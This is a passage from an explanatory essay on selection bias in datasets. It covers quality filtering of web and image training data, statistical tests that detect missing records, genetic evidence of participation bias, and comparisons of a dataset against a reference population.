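Removing duplicates is almost the reverse of outlier detection, because it discards documents for being too similar to others. *Olmo 3* reports removing 67% of its remaining documents as exact copies and then 23% of the rest as near copies, keeping the most recent version in each cluster of near copies. A text that appeared on 100 sites then counts about as much as one that appeared once. The dataset now represents distinct texts rather than web pages, and a surviving document doesn't show how many copies it had.

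### Quality scores measure likeness

The remaining pages usually get a quality score from a classifier. To build one, developers choose examples of good text, take ordinary web pages as the contrast, and train a model to distinguish them. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier gives a document $x$ the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(x)}{p_{\text{chosen}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

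where $p_{\text{chosen}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are how common such a document is among the chosen examples and on the web. The score is high for text that is typical of the examples, whether or not it is true or well written. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples were mostly answers to questions and conversations with chatbots.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, whose examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The copy could tell these from ordinary web pages with 92% accuracy, but it scored articles from factually reliable news outlets no higher than articles from unreliable ones. On essays from an English exam, the question a student had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did.

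The team then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school in a fully rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower on average than one in a fully urban county, and a doubling of local home values was associated with an increase of 1 point. All the school characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food.

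Classifiers trained on different examples of good text prefer different pages. Lucy and colleagues tested one trained on pages linked from Reddit. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, 43% of game developers' pages remained. Removing only the lowest-scoring tenth eliminated 31% of home inspectors' pages. Nearly all the filters in the study kept individuals' pages more often than organizations', and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores, so not every result favored the powerful.

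FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected by a score for educational value. A large language model rated about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model was trained to predict those ratings. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had an AI model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the rewritten pages passed the cut-off of 3 even though their originals had scored 2 or lower.

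### How a small gap grows at a strict cut-off

The effect of a 0.3-point difference on a scale of 0 to 5 depends on the cut-off. Suppose two groups write equal numbers of pages, and the pages' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.5 for group A and 1.2 for group B. The share of a group's pages that survives a cut-off $t$ is $1 - \Phi(t - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

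| Cut-off | Group A survives | Group B survives | Ratio | B's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 57.9% | 1.2 | 46% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 21.2% | 1.5 | 41% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 1.9 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.4 | 29% |

The ratio grows because a bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step away from its mean. If the gap were 0.6 points instead of 0.3, group A's pages would be 3.7 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 3.

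The surviving pages show almost no sign of this. With a cut-off of 3, their average score is 3.44 for group A and 3.40 for group B. To someone who examined only the filtered dataset, the groups would appear nearly equal in quality, and one would appear to have written less. An outlier detector would have no basis for flagging either group.

Real cut-offs are often this strict. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion of them and the standard cut-off of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion, or about 9%. Deas and colleagues found that documents labeled as African American Language made up 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. They also compared the scores 16 filters gave to web text labeled as African American Language or as the mainstream English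 associated with white Americans, and 13 of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their good examples, so including formal text doesn't always make a filter more likely to remove African American Language.

Some pipelines control how often a document appears in the training data, as well as whether it is included, instead of applying a single cut-off. *Olmo 3*'s developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, and drew more heavily on the higher tiers. They then mixed in other sources. Web pages supplied 76% of the final tokens, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. A collection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion because the mix repeated it more than four times.

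### Images and their captions

Image datasets are filtered in a similar way. A standard filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and a text into lists of numbers, which should be similar if the two match. The filter keeps pairs whose similarity exceeds a cut-off. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million captioned images from the web and kept the top 30%, as the developers of the DataComp dataset had done.

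CLIP learned mainly from English captions, so filtering with it keeps English captions more often than others. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of the data, and 48% of them passed the filter. This implies a pass rate of about 20% for all other languages combined and an English share of about 57% after filtering. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity terms.

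The researchers ran face-recognition software on 11,000 images with a single face. Before filtering, the software labeled 42.1% more faces male than female. After filtering, the difference was 63.9%. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already smaller. But among people who appeared to be under 20, girls were more common and more likely to pass, and images that a second method grouped as white passed less often than those it grouped as Black.

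Software guessed the age, gender and race of these people, and it makes more mistakes for some groups than others. The filtered dataset has a different mix of people, but the results don't prove that CLIP responds to a person's identity. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careful captions, and stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

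Developers filter web text because doing so improves results on the tests they use. *Blu-WERP* (2025), which presents another pipeline, notes that the developers of FineWeb and of DCLM, a rival dataset, both found substantial gains from adding a quality classifier to simple rules. Unfiltered web text is also a poor standard for judging whether a dataset is fair, because it contains huge amounts of spam, boilerplate and pornography, and few people want a model that represents those in proportion.

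The gains are uneven. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, which has no educational filter. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on science questions by 2.1 percentage points in models with 240 million parameters and 2.5 points in models with 1 billion. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the smaller models' accuracy by 5.0 points but lowered the larger models' by 4.4. A developer who tested only the smaller models on this second task would have wrongly expected the filter to help the larger ones.

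Benchmarks can also hide the harm filtering does when they leave out the people it affects. *FineVision* (2025) describes research by Pouget and colleagues in which restricting image data to English captions raised scores on Western-centered benchmarks but made models worse at understanding other cultures and at handling images from poorer households. Similarly, Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks contain little African American Language, so developers see no drop in scores when they remove it from training data.

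Whether a filter causes selection bias depends on the target population. If a model only has to answer exam questions, a dataset full of textbook-style prose may represent its task better than the open web does. The same dataset under-represents many users of a model meant to understand anyone who types a question.

Developers can reduce the drawbacks of filtering without giving it up. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes bad lines where possible instead of whole documents, and argues that keeping more text need not lower quality. Developers can also start with a broader mix and tighten the filter later. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the later phases of training used the top 50% of pages by educational score and then the top 35%. For other languages, developers may need new classifiers. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that FineWeb's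 English-trained classifier did not transfer well to Portuguese, and describes a replacement trained on 110,000 Portuguese documents.

### Pages that never reached the filter

Comparing data before and after a filter gives unusually strong evidence about that filter. The auditor has every rejected document and can rerun the same software, so the selection probability for any identifiable group is the number of its documents kept divided by the number that went in. An auditor with only the finished dataset can't calculate this. For example, *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) finds that the United States is the most common country in DataComp's captions, with 13.55% of those it could place, but an auditor can't tell from that figure alone how much is due to the CLIP filter and how much to the makeup of the web.

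But the count covers only that one step. Suppose two communities each write 10,000 pages, and a crawler fetches 5,000 from the first and 500 from the second. If a filter keeps 10% of each group's fetched pages, the dataset contains 500 pages from the first community and 50 from the second. The audit would correctly find that the filter treats them equally, although the second community's pages were only a tenth as likely to end up in the dataset. Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

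Audits of filters can also miss pages that an earlier filter removed. Lucy and colleagues began with pages that one language identifier had already rated as probably English, so their results leave out any English page it rejected.

Much of what people say never becomes a web page. Deas and colleagues also ran their 16 filters on transcripts of everyday conversations in African American Language, and 11 of the filters were more likely to keep these transcripts than song lyrics or social media posts in the same variety. But few such transcripts are online for filters to select.

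## Tests that use only the dataset itself

Some methods look for selection bias without a census or any other outside data. Many combinations of population and selection rule can produce the same dataset, so each method has to rely on an assumption instead. It may assume that the population has a certain shape, that the records are in order of collection, or that the analyst knows which variables cause which. Geneticists can make the most reliable assumptions because they can use the laws of inheritance.

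### Fitting a bell curve with a piece missing

Kaltenpoth and Vreeken developed two methods for finding a cut in a single dataset. The first, EXP, assumes that the population belongs to a known exponential family, a set of distributions whose densities have the form

$$p_\theta(x) = h(x)\exp\big(\eta(\theta)\cdot T(x) - A(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, such as the mean and spread of a bell curve. All members of a family cover the same range of values, and no two members have the same shape over even part of that range. A fragment of the distribution therefore determines the rest, much as an arc determines a circle.

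EXP also assumes a form for the selection rule. A record enters the dataset if $a \cdot x + \zeta\epsilon > 0$, where $a \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the recorded variables plus a constant, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\zeta$ sets the amount of noise. When $\zeta = 0$, the rule is a straight-line cut, and the theorem described earlier covers it for every exponential family. When there is noise, a similar theorem applies only if both the population and the noise are normally distributed.

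Given $n$ records, EXP looks for the parameters that maximize the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a \cdot x_i + \zeta\epsilon > 0) - n \log P_\theta(a \cdot X + \zeta\epsilon > 0)$$

The log-likelihood $\ell$ is the logarithm of the selection formula, with an assumed form for the population and for the selection probability. The search starts from a random guess and repeatedly adjusts $\theta$, then $a$, then $\zeta$, each time in the direction that raises $\ell$. It may stop at a solution that is not the best. The method then reports $(\ell_0 - \ell)/\ell_0$ as its confidence, where $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood of a fit that allows no selection.

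### Half a bell curve

Suppose a file contains 1,000 positive numbers whose histogram looks like the right half of a bell curve, a shape called half-normal. If the full curve had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the numbers in the file have a mean of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.60.

An analyst who assumes a bell-curve population will find overwhelming evidence of selection. The best-fitting complete bell curve has an average log-likelihood of −0.913 per record, while a bell curve cut at zero reaches −0.726. Over 1,000 records the difference adds up to 187, so the data are about $10^{81}$ times as probable under the cut. EXP's confidence would be 0.20. (That figure depends on the units of measurement. If every number in the file were ten times as large, it would be 0.06, so it is better for ranking similar datasets than for judging one alone.)

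But the population may itself be half-normal. Half-normal distributions with different spreads form their own exponential family, and an analyst who assumes that family gets the same −0.726 without any cut. This analyst would conclude that nobody is missing, while one who assumes a cut would conclude that half the population is. More data of the same kind would not show which analyst is right.

If a dataset has no negative numbers, knowing what the numbers measure might show whether negative ones were left out. The sizes of the errors of 1,000 kitchen scales can't be negative, so nothing is missing. But if the numbers are the amounts by which investment funds beat the market, the funds that did worse than the market have probably been left out.

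### Looking for a broken symmetry

The second method, INV, assumes that the population looks the same after some rotation, as a round cloud of points does, and searches for places where the data lack that symmetry. It doesn't need a family of distributions.

In a simple example, a population has two independent, normally distributed variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Selection removes everyone whose first value is −1 or lower, about 16% of the population. Rotating the full population by 180 degrees around the origin would leave its distribution unchanged. When an analyst rotates 1,000 of the remaining points this way, about 811 land among other observed points. The other 189, which had a first value above 1, land in the empty region below −1. A line separating those 189 from the observed points lies close to the true cutoff.

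INV has to find the rotation as well as the cut. It scores a rotation $U$ by how close the rotated points lie to the original ones:

$$L(U) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \exp\left(-\lambda\,\lVert Ux_i - x_j \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of records and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. A rotated point that lands far from all observed points adds almost nothing to the score. The procedure finds a rotation with a high score, sets aside the points whose removal raises the average, and searches again with the rest. Once the rotation and the set-aside points stop changing, a standard classifier draws a straight boundary between the observed data and the places where the set-aside points landed.

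Kaltenpoth and Vreeken prove that a suitable symmetry makes it possible to identify a straight cut that removes less than half of the population. The half-normal example just misses this condition because its cut removes exactly half. Reflecting the data around zero moves every value into the empty half, which leaves no data for checking whether the population was symmetric.

The symmetry also has to be a specific one. Any continuous distribution of a single variable without gaps, including the half-normal, stays the same under a function that swaps its lowest tenth of values with its highest tenth, its second-lowest tenth with its second-highest, and so on. Assuming that a population has *some* symmetry therefore hardly restricts what its distribution can be. The useful assumption in INV is that the symmetry is a rotation.

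### Penguins and distant planets

In simulations, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken generated datasets of 1,000 selected records and measured how closely each method's boundary matched the true one. EXP did slightly better than INV when the population followed a bell curve. INV did significantly better when the population followed a t-distribution, which is also symmetrical but has more extreme values, so EXP was fitting the wrong shape. Both beat kernel mean matching, a method for comparing two datasets, even though the researchers gave it a second dataset. Estimates with higher confidence tended to be more accurate. These datasets all contained a cut, so the simulations measure how well the methods locate selection, but not how often they would report it where there is none.

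The researchers then used real measurements of three species of penguin from Palmer Station in Antarctica. They created the selection themselves by keeping only the lightest 80% of each species. Heavier penguins tend to have longer bills and flippers, so this also affected those measurements. INV's boundary was almost identical to that of a standard classifier with access to the removed penguins. The result is encouraging because the right answer was known, but it doesn't show whether the original penguins were a fair sample.

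The other real dataset was a catalog of planets that orbit other stars. It contains few planets around stars that are both distant and dim, and the correlation between the logarithm of a star's distance and its magnitude (which is higher for dimmer stars) is negative and highly significant. INV's boundary cuts off the corner with the distant, dim stars, which makes sense because astronomers need more light to detect planets around more distant stars.

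Nobody has a complete list of planets to check that boundary against. The case for selection also assumes, as cosmology does, that the universe is roughly the same everywhere, so a star's true brightness shouldn't depend on its distance from Earth. Given that assumption, the correlation is already strong evidence of selection, and INV adds an estimate of where the cut lies.

### Does the order of the records matter?

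A file may also keep its records in the order of collection. *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) presents a test for whether similar records tend to lie close together in the file. If they do, something about the collection may have changed along the way.

For each record, the test finds the $k$ records with the most similar features, normally with $k = 10$. It then calculates the index distance to each, which is the number of places between them in the file. The 8th and 108th records have an index distance of 100 however similar they are. In a file of $N$ records, the share of all pairs with an index distance of $d$ or less is

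$$B(d) = \sum_{d'=1}^{d} \frac{2(N-d')}{N(N-1)} = \frac{d(2N-d-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The test statistic is the largest gap between this curve and the corresponding curve for similar records, $\hat F(d)$:

$$T = \max_d \left|\hat F(d) - B(d)\right|$$

Some gap will appear by chance, and standard formulas for its likely size don't apply because each record belongs to many pairs. The test therefore shuffles the order of the file 25 times, recalculates $T$ each time, and fits a smooth curve to the results. The p-value is the probability, according to that curve, of a gap at least as large as the one in the original file. Shuffling doesn't change which records are similar, so the test has to find similar records, its slowest step, only once.

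Cummings and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. A neural network trained on other images converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and the test compared these lists without using the class labels. The researchers ran each of four scenarios 50 times.

| Scenario | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10,000 | P-values spread evenly, as they should |
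| Sorted by class | 10,000 | Low p-values |
| Mix of classes drifts over time | 5,000 | Low p-values in almost every run |
| 250 airplanes in a row, halfway through | 2,500 | Low p-values in almost every run |

The sorted file is an easy case. With 1,000 images per class, every pair within a class has an index distance below 1,000, compared with only 19% of all pairs in the file. If every image's nearest neighbors belonged to its own class, $T$ would be at least 0.81.

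The method can also score each record by the index distances to its neighbors. A plot of these scores in file order showed a clear dip at the run of airplanes. An analyst could use such a dip to find the week when a survey team visited only one village, or the point where a web scraper saved many frames of the same video.

The test cannot detect a bias that stays the same throughout. If rural people were always a quarter as likely as city people to be included in the health survey, the 200 rural records would be scattered evenly among the 800 city ones, just as in a fair sample, and the test would find nothing. Even a large change in the bias can have little effect on the result. If the rural share rose from 10% in the first half of the survey to 30% in the second, and each record's nearest neighbors were a random selection from its own group, 53% of similar pairs would come from the same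 half of the file, compared with 50% of all pairs.

The test relies on the order of the records, so it doesn't work if the file has been shuffled. Cummings and colleagues point out that shuffling makes a dataset look like a random sample without making it more representative. Many published datasets have already been shuffled or sorted, so their order may not reflect how the records were collected.

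A low p-value isn't proof of selection bias either. If a survey team visited every district in turn and interviewed a representative sample in each, the file would fail the test because neighbors resemble one another. In one of the paper's simulations, the test correctly detected a pattern because each value depended on the previous three, even though the population didn't change. The test may also detect a real change over time. In that case, the paper recommends testing a model on the most recent records rather than on a random sample of the file, since recent records are likely to be more like the data the model will be used on.

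### Comparing shifts across contexts

A third approach uses data from several contexts, such as hospitals, time periods or experimental conditions. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses differences between contexts to distinguish selection from hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable influences two or more recorded ones. Both can create misleading correlations, and a single dataset is often not enough to tell them apart.

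Suppose two offices of a company record job applicants' education, test scores and interview ratings. Half of all applicants have a degree. Test scores average 60 for applicants with a degree and 50 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If the first office keeps records only of people who score above 50, 63% of the people in its file have a degree. If the second office keeps only those above 60, the figure is 76%. Changing the cutoff changes the distribution of scores among people with the same education, and also the distribution of education, which is a cause of the scores.

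Now suppose that both offices keep all their records, but more applicants at the second office have taken a coaching course, which the records don't mention. The course improves test scores and interview ratings, so both are higher at the second office among people with the same education. The share with a degree is still 50% at both offices, because the course has no effect on who went to university.

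Nanavati and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. When a selection rule changes between contexts, it shifts the variables on which selection depends and all of their direct and indirect causes. When a hidden confounder changes, it shifts only the variables it directly influences. A variable "shifts" if its distribution given its recorded direct causes changes. The theorem assumes one hidden variable and no other changes between the two contexts. Exceptions, in which effects cancel exactly, are infinitely rare.

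The algorithm, called STRUBI, needs a causal graph, a diagram of which recorded variables cause which. It works as follows:

1. For each variable and each pair of contexts, test whether the variable's distribution given its direct causes differs.
2. For each variable, group together the contexts in which that distribution is the same.
3. Compare the groupings of every pair of variables using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when two groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical.
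4. Collect variables with similar groupings into sets. If the average agreement within a set is below 0.1, label it unbiased.
5. For each remaining set $A$, calculate its coverage:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \frac{|A|}{|\mathrm{anc}(A)|}$$

The denominator counts the variables in $A$ and all their recorded ancestors. The algorithm reports selection if the coverage is at least 0.6 and confounding otherwise.

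In the first office example, education and test scores shift together. Education has no recorded causes, so the coverage is $2/2 = 1$, which correctly indicates selection. In the coaching example, test scores and interview ratings shift together and education is their only other ancestor, so the coverage is $2/3 = 0.67$. That is above 0.6, so STRUBI would wrongly report selection. If the graph also included a cause of education, such as parents' income, the coverage would be $2/4 = 0.5$ and STRUBI would correctly report no selection. The ratio is a rough guide when a graph has few variables.

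A confounder can also have a coverage of 1 if the variables it influences include all their own ancestors. The paper argues for choosing selection as the explanation in such cases because it requires fewer arrows in the diagram. The data can't confirm that this simpler explanation is correct.

The researchers tested STRUBI on simulated systems of 3 to 13 variables, with twice as many contexts as variables. The simulated selection was strong, keeping only the top 15% of records ranked by a hidden variable. When given the variables that had truly shifted, STRUBI classified every case correctly. It did less well when it had to detect the shifts itself, but still outperformed five other methods by a wide margin. A causal graph learned from the data worked about as well as the true one. However, the simulation excluded confounders that influence a complete set of ancestors, which are the hardest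 to distinguish from selection.

The researchers also tested STRUBI on a well-known dataset of eleven proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, measured under different experimental treatments. To imitate confounding, they deleted the column for one protein, PKC. To imitate selection, they kept only the cells in the top fifth for PKC and then deleted the column. STRUBI identified the type of bias correctly both times. In the selection test, it found six of PKC's eight ancestors but also named three other molecules. The role of those three depends on which published graph of the cell is right.

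Few ordinary datasets meet the method's requirements. It needs many contexts, enough records in each, and a causal graph without loops. It also assumes that most causal relationships stay the same across contexts and that the rest change independently. These assumptions may fail for hospitals, which can easily differ in testing policy, patients and equipment all at once. The theorem covers a selection rule that changes between contexts, so it offers no guarantee if every hospital leaves out the same people in the same way.

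### Sex and the wrong chromosomes

Genetic studies can start from a fact about the population that is known without a survey. People have 22 pairs of chromosomes besides the sex chromosomes, and a child's sex doesn't affect which variants the child inherits on them. Each of these variants should therefore be equally common in males and females at conception. If one is more common in one sex among a study's participants, something between conception and the final dataset must have caused the difference.

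Pirastu, Cordioli and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic analyses identify widespread sex-differential participation bias*, ran a genome-wide association study, which scans the genome for variants that are more common in people with a given trait. The trait was sex, so the study should have found nothing outside the sex chromosomes, but it found 158 separate signals among 2,462,132 customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. In NSHG-PM's *Biobanks Beware*, Pirastu said that if the two groups had been patients and healthy people instead of men and women, "it would have looked perfectly legit".

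The odds-ratio formula from the discussion of volunteers multiplies the population's odds ratio by a fraction made up of selection probabilities, and researchers usually know neither. Here the laws of inheritance make the population's odds ratio 1, so the odds ratio in the dataset equals that fraction.

For example, a variant of the *FTO* gene that raises body weight was more common in male than in female participants, with an odds ratio of 1.02. This would happen if the variant made men 3% and women 5% less likely to take part, since $0.97/0.95 = 1.02$. If it made both 5% less likely to take part, the ratio would be 1 and the check would find nothing, even though the variant would be underrepresented in the data. The check therefore detects only participation bias that differs between the sexes.

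The team considered two other explanations. The first was laboratory error, because the probes that read a variant sometimes also attach to a similar stretch of DNA on a sex chromosome, which creates a false difference between men and women. Of the 78 signals the researchers could check directly, 18 might have had this cause, and 49 passed this and several other strict filters. The second was that some variants kill more men than women, or the reverse, before those people can join a study. But the differences were about the same size among participants aged 30 or younger, and few people their age had died.

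Comparing studies gave the best evidence for participation bias. Variants outside the sex chromosomes appeared to explain 3.0% of the variation in sex at 23andMe and 2.3% in UK Biobank, which both rely on volunteers. These variants explained no significant share in three studies that required little or no effort from participants. One of these, iPSYCH in Denmark, used blood samples routinely taken from newborn babies. The three studies were smaller, so less likely to detect a weak effect, but an effect caused by differences in survival should have appeared in all five.

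The bias differed between datasets. Variants associated with more education were more common in women than men in UK Biobank but less common in women at 23andMe. Census figures confirmed the UK Biobank result, since the education gap between participants and the general population was larger for women. Participants' answers alone would have been misleading, because men in UK Biobank reported more schooling than women.

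Lee and Han (2022), in *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias*, worked out the theory behind these findings. A variant's apparent effect on sex is proportional to the difference between its effects on women's and men's participation. If the variant affected both equally, the 1.3-percentage-point gap between women's and men's overall participation rates in UK Biobank would be too small to explain the results. They also show that when few people participate, analyzing men and women separately and then combining the results removes nearly all of this bias.

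Other researchers have interpreted the same kind of data differently. *Polygenic signals of sex differences in selection in humans* attributes differences between men and women in UK Biobank to natural selection, and reports that these differences persisted after controls for errors involving the sex chromosomes. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites Kasimatis and colleagues, who traced many of the apparent links in UK Biobank to such errors. According to *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, an early study that reported natural selection at hundreds of places in the genome had mostly found false positives.

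Ming and Harpak (2026), in *Drivers of systemic male-female allele frequency divergence in humans*, tried to separate these explanations by looking for differences that appear in three independent genetic datasets. They found twelve genes with evidence in all three datasets, but only three of the twelve remained when they used a method that accounts for longer genes having more chances of a false positive. Agreement between datasets makes it less likely that one study's recruitment caused the differences. It doesn't rule out participation bias, because a disease or personality trait might discourage the same people from joining any study. For example, one of the twelve genes is associated with autism, schizophrenia and depression, all of which could affect whether people take part.

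The contrast between volunteer studies and the others suggests that participation accounts for much of what Pirastu and colleagues found, but it can't show whether participation explains any particular variant. Researchers can still check their own results against the 158 signals. *Large-scale genome-wide analyses of stuttering* did this for its 57 genetic regions and found that six overlapped, so those six may partly reflect who took part in the study.

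Geneticists can apply the same reasoning to a negative control, a trait that should have no connection with the variants they are studying. If variants linked to heart disease also seem to predict hair color, selection may have created the connection. Barry and colleagues show in a simulation that an overall average can easily hide the problem. Only 30% of the simulated participants answered a follow-up questionnaire, and education influenced who did. The test statistics for a negative control were 1.31 times as large as chance would produce across the whole genome, but 19 times as large among variants linked to education. According to the review, a positive result can also have causes other than selection, and a negative one doesn't rule selection out.

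### Genes that relatives share

Comparing men and women misses any variant that affects both sexes' participation equally. *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* (Benonisdottir and Kong, 2023) describes a way to detect such variants by comparing relatives who both joined a study.

At any point in the genome, two siblings have inherited the same copies from both parents with probability 1/4, from only one parent with probability 1/2, and from neither with probability 1/4. This is random, so a variant should be equally common in the segments that siblings share and the segments they don't. But if a variant makes people more likely to take part in a study, a shared copy raises both siblings' chances of taking part, while an unshared copy raises only one sibling's. Among pairs who both took part, the variant will therefore be more common in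 the shared segments.

Suppose half of all copies in the population are of the type that encourages participation, and each such copy makes a person 1.1 times as likely to join. (Real effects are much smaller.) Among participating siblings who share one copy, the odds that the shared copy is of this type are $1.1^2 = 1.21$, a frequency of 54.8%. For the unshared copies the odds are 1.1, a frequency of 52.4%, which is 2.4 percentage points lower. The frequency among all participants is also 52.4%, 2.4 points above the population's 50%. Anyone with the dataset can measure the gap between shared and unshared copies, and it is almost the same as the gap between participants and the population, which normally can't be measured without data on people who didn't join.

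Benonisdottir and Kong applied this idea to 16,668 pairs of siblings and 4,427 pairs of parents and children in UK Biobank. For parents and children, they compared the copy a parent had passed on with the one the parent had not. Only one variant passed the usual significance threshold, and the researchers considered it only suggestive. They therefore combined the small effects of about 500,000 variants into a single score and calculated it for 272,409 other participants who had no close relatives in the study.

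On average, people with higher scores had more education and lower body weight, and women with higher scores had their first child later. People with higher scores were also more likely to take part when UK Biobank invited them to later studies of diet and physical activity. This is good evidence that the score captures a real tendency to participate, because the researchers calculated it without using any of these traits, and because the results for education and weight match known differences between UK Biobank and the population. The genetic correlation between education and the tendency to participate was only 0.37, which suggests that correcting a dataset for education alone would leave much of the bias in place.

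Benonisdottir and Kong estimated that genes account for 12.5% of the variation in people's underlying tendency to join UK Biobank. If so, the genetic part of that tendency is 0.72 standard deviations higher on average among participants than in the population. They found no significant difference between men and women in how the score relates to other traits. They say the score was not designed to detect variants that affect the sexes differently, so such variants may still exist, although this result has sometimes been cited against the findings of Pirastu and colleagues.

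Small errors can look like the signal. At first, the more common version of a variant tended to look overrepresented in shared segments throughout the genome. The researchers traced this to mistakes in reading the DNA and in working out which segments siblings shared. In one complicated region, 17 variants seemed highly significant when they compared shared and unshared copies within pairs of siblings. None was significant when they compared siblings who shared both copies with siblings who shared neither, which avoids most of these errors. They concluded that the 17 were false alarms and excluded the region.

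The method detects selection only to the extent that it is related to genes. If people who lived far from an assessment center were less likely to join for reasons unconnected with their DNA, the segments shared by relatives would show no sign of it. Knowing which genes make people more likely to participate also doesn't reveal how far the average participant's weight or income differs from the population's. In *Participation bias in the estimation of heritability and genetic correlation*, Song, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2025) used the results from relatives to correct estimates of how strongly genes influence twelve traits. For education, the estimate rose from 21.1% to 22.4%. The correction also required the population average of each trait, which they took from the Health Survey for England.

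## Comparing a dataset with a reference population

Analysts can check for selection bias more directly if they have a reference sample, which is outside data that represent the target population, such as a census or a probability survey. They don't have to assume a shape for the population's distribution or know which variables cause which. But the reference sample has to be accurate, and analysts can compare only the variables that it records.

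### Group shares

The simplest check compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the population. If group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the dataset and $q_i$ of the population, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance between the dataset and the reference population is the share of records that would have to change groups for the two to match. In the health survey, 80% of the records come from city residents and 20% from rural ones. If a census shows an even split, the distance is $(0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3$.

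Matching shares can be misleading when each variable is compared separately. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young women, old women, young men and old men. A dataset of 500 young women and 500 old men would match the population's shares by sex and by age, but it would contain no old women or young men.

| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 (250 expected) | 0 (250 expected) | 500 (500 expected) |
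| Men | 0 (250 expected) | 500 (250 expected) | 500 (500 expected) |
| Total | 500 (500 expected) | 500 (500 expected) | 1,000 |

The distance is 0 for sex and 0 for age, but 0.5 for the four combinations of the two. A model trained on these records couldn't separate the effects of age from those of sex, because every woman is young and every man is old.

Real surveys have a milder version of this problem. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scores a sample as 1 minus its total variation distance from the reference population, so a perfect match scores 1. Hadfield and Konya applied the index to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI with roughly 1,000 participants per round.

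| Groups compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country, gender and age combined | 0.34 |

Part of the drop is unavoidable, because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age in the right proportions. Even an ideal choice of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79.

Having too many people from a group affects the index as much as having too few, but too few is usually worse. Analysts can correct a known mismatch by giving each record in group $i$ a weight of $q_i/p_i$, but large weights make the results noisier. After weighting, $N$ records are about as informative as a random sample of $N / \sum_i (q_i^2/p_i)$. Suppose 10% of a population is rural. A sample of 1,000 that is 1% rural and one that is 19% rural both score 0.91. After weighting, the first is about as informative as a random sample of 550,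 and the second as one of 950. Weighting can't correct a sample that has no rural people.

The World Values Survey, a much larger project, scored only 0.20 for country, gender and age combined because it covers fewer countries. But within the groups it reached, its effective sample size averaged 5,695, compared with 189 for Global Dialogues. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend reporting both the score and the effective sample size. They also note that a sample can score well and still be biased if the people who took part were unusual for their group.

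### Searching for missing combinations

Population figures for very specific groups often don't exist. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a search that doesn't need them. It looks for combinations of attributes with fewer records than a minimum that the user sets.

A pattern in this search gives a value for some attributes and leaves the others open, as in "women of any age". With three yes-or-no attributes there are $3^3 = 27$ patterns, because each attribute can be yes, no or open. With 13 there are about 1.6 million, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical.

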